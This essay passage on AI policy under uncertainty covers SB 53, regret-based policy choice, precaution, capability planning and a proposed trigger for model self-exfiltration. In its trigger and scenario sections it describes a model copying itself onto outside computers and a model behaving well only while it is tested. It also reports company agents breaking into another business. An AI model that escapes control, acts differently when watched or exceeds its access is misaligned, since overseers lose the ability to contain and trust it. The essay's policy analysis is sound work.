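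A year later, Newsom signed SB 53 after experts he had appointed recommended more transparency. It requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state, and protect employees who raise concerns. These risks include a model evading its developer's control. The law doesn't require outside audits or a way to shut models down, and it doesn't forbid releasing a dangerous model. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ calculations as SB 1047 to identify the most advanced models, although Newsom had criticized that bill for focusing on size. A crude threshold does less harm in a law that mostly requires disclosure, because a company covered by mistake has to file reports but can still release its model.

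### How much evidence to ask for

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a very high standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect certain risks. They add that calls for "evidence-based policy" helped delay regulation of tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s, which protected those industries.

Comparing demands for evidence of AI risk to the tobacco industry's demands is only partly fair. By 1964 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, so tobacco companies were resisting evidence that already existed. The evidence that people could lose control of a superintelligent machine is much weaker. People can demand evidence insincerely, as the tobacco companies did, but others make the same demand sincerely.

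The remedy Casper and colleagues propose doesn't depend on the comparison. They argue that regulation should first aim to find out about the risks, and they list 15 goals that would help. They found that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, Britain and the United States could all do substantially more of this. Their proposal addresses a weakness in waiting for evidence. AI companies hold much of the evidence and have little reason to publish whatever makes them look bad, so a government that waits without requiring them to share information may learn very little.

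Narayanan and Kapoor support gathering evidence too, but they oppose limits on development. They think the state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they consider estimates of extinction risk too unreliable to justify limits. They also doubt that limits would work, because many organizations know how to build powerful models, the cost of training a model of any given ability keeps falling, and a malicious group would ignore a licensing law. They argue that if everyone relied on a few approved models, one flaw could expose every business that used them. In their 2026 essay, they say models anyone can download are only months behind the best private ones, so limits could gain a few months at most.

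Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, by which they mean preparing to limit the damage when something goes wrong. When computer worms began to spread across the internet, people improved browsers and operating systems, paid for reports of flaws and tested software automatically, rather than banning computers. To guard against AI-assisted biological attacks, Narayanan and Kapoor would have companies that sell synthetic DNA check their orders, which would also protect people from attackers who don't use AI.

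Focusing on resilience is good advice for dealing with attackers, since there will always be some and no single barrier will stop them all. It is much less convincing for superintelligence, because resilience means being able to recover, and people can't recover from extinction or from permanently losing control. A few months' delay could also be valuable if defenders used it to fix their systems. Kapoor and Narayanan partly accept this when they say that testing models before release could give defenders more time.

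Under one proposed standard, a government measure is "extraordinary" to the extent that it restricts people before any harm has happened, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of government. The more of these criteria a measure meets, the stronger its justification should be. The Commerce Department's order to suspend Fable 5 meets at least the first two, since it was based on what tests showed the model could do for attackers. But when a company's own agents break into another business, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, the developer is the responsible party, so restricting it doesn't meet the second criterion. Rules about loss of control therefore need less justification under this standard than rules about misuse.

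A reviewer for the legal site Jotwell adds that their argument doesn't extend to laws against harms that AI already does, such as deepfakes.

### Doing well if the risk is high

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm "even if the risk is negligible". A reader asked in a comment whether the policies should also do more good than harm if the risk is high.

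Some made-up numbers show why this matters. Each is the value of a policy's results compared with a world with no new policy and no serious risk.

| Policy | If the risk is negligible | If the risk is high |
|---|---|---|
| No new policy | 0 | −100 |
| Testing and incident reporting | +1 | −60 |
| Strict limits on development | −30 | −20 |

Testing is the only policy in the table that does good if the risk is negligible, so it is the choice under Narayanan and Kapoor's rule. But someone who refuses to put a probability on either column could compare the policies by regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best one in the same column. With no new policy, the largest regret is 80, because strict limits would have given −20 instead of −100. The largest regret is 40 for testing and 31 for strict limits. A government that wanted to minimize its largest regret would choose strict limits.

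Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the −20, because they think limits would make a catastrophe more likely. If the figure were −110, testing would be the best policy in both columns. So the answer can depend entirely on whether limits would work, which people can study without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is. Someone comparing regrets doesn't need probabilities but still has to estimate what each policy would achieve.

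"AI as Normal Technology" recommends that governments cautiously promote competition and open models for now, which would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. It also recommends that governments get better at changing course if AI develops differently. But they can change course only if the policy is reversible, and nobody can recall an open model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

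### Precaution, scenarios and capabilities

The precautionary principle is the best-known rule for acting without agreed probabilities. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. This version contradicts the second premise of the prematurity argument, that acting on a problem is worthwhile only when people understand the problem well enough. But it doesn't identify which measures are cost-effective. A stronger version settles which measure to take by forbidding an activity until someone shows that it is safe.

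The main objection to the strong version, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein has pressed, is that it forbids everything, including precautions. It would rule out both developing AI and stopping, because nobody can show that either is safe. A pause might delay treatments that would have saved many lives, or let a less careful country take the lead. Sarma and colleagues add that the harms of too much precaution are easy to overlook, because nobody can count the inventions that people never tried to make. This objection succeeds against the strong version but not the Rio version, so the case for cheap and reversible measures still stands.

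In a 2026 report for RAND, Sarma and colleagues advise using forecasts the way military planners use scenarios. (Language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it.) Planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without agreeing on how likely one is, because it is plausible, would matter enormously and takes a long time to prepare for. For AI, investments such as expert staff, good tests and contacts with other governments make sense on any timeline. Others make sense only if human-level AI is close, or only if it isn't, and governments should state openly which they are assuming.

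They would also let different events trigger different policies. A model that can help somebody design a dangerous germ is a security problem as soon as it exists, so safety rules should apply based on what a model can do, even before a company sells it. Help for people who lose their jobs can wait until there are signs of job losses, but a government needs years to build the system to deliver it. Investment in research should continue regardless of the forecasts.

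Governments often plan for the wrong scenarios. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) note in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that an influenza pandemic topped Britain's list of national risks from 2008 to 2020. Britain's preparations failed against COVID-19 because they didn't allow for people spreading the disease without symptoms. Britain's security assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and any risk less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year. An official who follows those rules can exclude superintelligence without considering how bad it would be.

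They propose to plan around what a government must be able to do. Their method has three steps:

1. Collect varied scenarios of AI crises. For each type of crisis, they choose three yes-or-no features, such as whether somebody intended the harm, and look for a scenario for each of the eight combinations.
2. Judge every government capability against every scenario. Raters ask whether it would apply, whether officials could use it in time without special preparation, and whether anything could replace it. They also score how well it would work and how much harm it would do to others.
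3. Choose a decision rule. A cautious government might want only capabilities that help in many scenarios and rarely backfire, while another might pay for whatever is indispensable in the very worst ones.

In the pilot, the ability to mobilize institutions and act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. It ranked lower when the rule counted only actions that would stop a crisis outright, and containing the AI system ranked highest under that rule. If this pattern holds, governments could start work on coordination before deciding how much risk they will accept.

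In their small pilot, Mengesha and colleagues rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings each, and they describe their rankings as tentative. The method still relies partly on judgements of probability, because somebody has to decide which scenarios to include. They mention an American set of 15 planning scenarios in which 12 were about terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities. A set with many scenarios about runaway AI would also skew the list. Their method makes such choices visible, so critics can object to them.

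### From an observation to a measure

A trigger is an observable event, chosen in advance, that puts a stronger measure into effect. Triggers are an attractive compromise because a limit that applies only after a warning imposes little burden if the warning never comes. Mengesha and colleagues describe a scenario in which an unreleased model copies itself onto rented computers outside the company. They don't propose triggers, but this event could easily be made into one. Someone would have to detect the copying, and some agency would have to be responsible and have the legal power to make the owner of the computers switch them off.

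A government could write the trigger like this:

1. **Observation.** Independent testers give a model ordinary tools and 100 varied tasks, none of which involves escaping. They count the runs in which it starts a copy of itself on an outside computer.
2. **Threshold.** The trigger is five or more such runs.
3. **Responsibility.** The testers tell a named agency within a day, and the company has a week to show that they made a mistake.
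4. **Measure.** Until the model passes a new set of tests, the company may not release it or let it use the internet, even internally.
5. **End.** The restriction lapses after 90 days unless the agency renews it and publishes its reasons.

If the runs are independent and the model escapes in 10% of them, the chance of five or more escapes in 100 runs is about 98%. If it escapes in only 1%, the chance is 0.3%. So the test distinguishes the two models well, but a model that escapes in 1% of runs may still be dangerous. A company that gave it 10,000 such tasks a day would expect 100 escapes a day. The threshold should therefore depend on how widely the company plans to use the model, and a model used on that scale would need a much larger test.

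The trigger would also fail if the model recognized the test and behaved well until it was over. Testers could reduce this risk by using realistic tasks and watching how the model behaves inside the company, but passing would still be weaker evidence than failing.

Sarma and colleagues warn against automatic "trip wires", thresholds that would set off a predetermined policy response. AI has already passed professional examinations and beaten tests that researchers expected to remain difficult for years, and no single one of these results changed policy much. Sarma and colleagues think people can't define good thresholds in advance, will disagree about what the thresholds mean, and will need to fit the response to circumstances nobody foresaw. They recommend using thresholds to start a reassessment instead.

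Their worry is reasonable, but a reassessment is easy to delay, especially when a company stands to lose billions. Thresholds can also be hard to judge. Anthropic promised to tighten security once AI doubled the pace of its research, and outsiders disagreed about whether the company had reached that point. A sensible compromise is to make a short, reversible restriction automatic, which protects people while experts argue, and to leave anything longer to a reassessment.

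### Laws and promises in late 2026

By late 2026 governments had adopted few limits on development, and most of their rules asked companies for information or plans.

| Measure | Where it stood | What it mainly rests on |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Speculative catastrophes, though companies report real incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | Applies from January 2027 | Much the same |
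| EU duties for the most capable general-purpose models | Applied since August 2025 | Mostly speculative risks, including loss of control |
| EU bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material | From 2 December 2026 | Observed harm |
| White House accord | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 | Both |
| Amodei's pacing proposal | Partly adopted by two companies | Speculative risk, with recent incidents as evidence |
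| Sanders and Casar's ban on superintelligence | A bill | Speculative risk |

The EU acted more quickly against harms with known victims. The package that added the bans on abusive images also postponed the EU's duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Mengesha and colleagues say that the EU's duty to report serious incidents has applied since August 2026. But it covers high-risk systems, so it may achieve little until the postponed rules take effect.

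The White House accord shows how far official attitudes have moved since 2016. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a document with "Super Intelligence" in its title. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Narayanan and Kapoor could mostly support these measures. But nobody can enforce the accord in court, and it doesn't stop a company from releasing a model that an auditor thinks is dangerous.

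Dario Amodei goes further in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He calls for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, then for companies to coordinate the pace of progress, and finally for cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and OpenAI promised to match it. Evaluators would be useful even if superintelligence never arrives, because they would also find ordinary faults. Coordinated slowing, however, would delay useful products and might help companies avoid competition, so it needs much better evidence that the danger is real and that rivals would keep to the agreement. Mengesha and colleagues note that Anthropic's own safety policy now makes any slowdown depend on competitors taking measures that Anthropic can verify.

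An important group of measures falls between responses to speculative risk and responses to observed harm. When the Commerce Department suspended Fable 5, officials had evidence of what the model could do, but no victims. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did real but limited damage, and people disagree about whether the break-in was a sign of something worse. Governments increasingly have this kind of evidence, which they lacked in 2016. It can justify stronger security and tests before release, even though it doesn't settle whether a superintelligence would escape control.

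The new reporting laws also depend on somebody in government being able to act on the reports. In their pilot, Mengesha and colleagues found that a government would have to prepare all but one of the 13 rated capabilities before a crisis, and that some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of them at once. They suggest choosing a lead agency for each type of crisis now and checking which companies and foreign regulators it could call on. Governments could do both at little cost without predicting when human-level AI will arrive.
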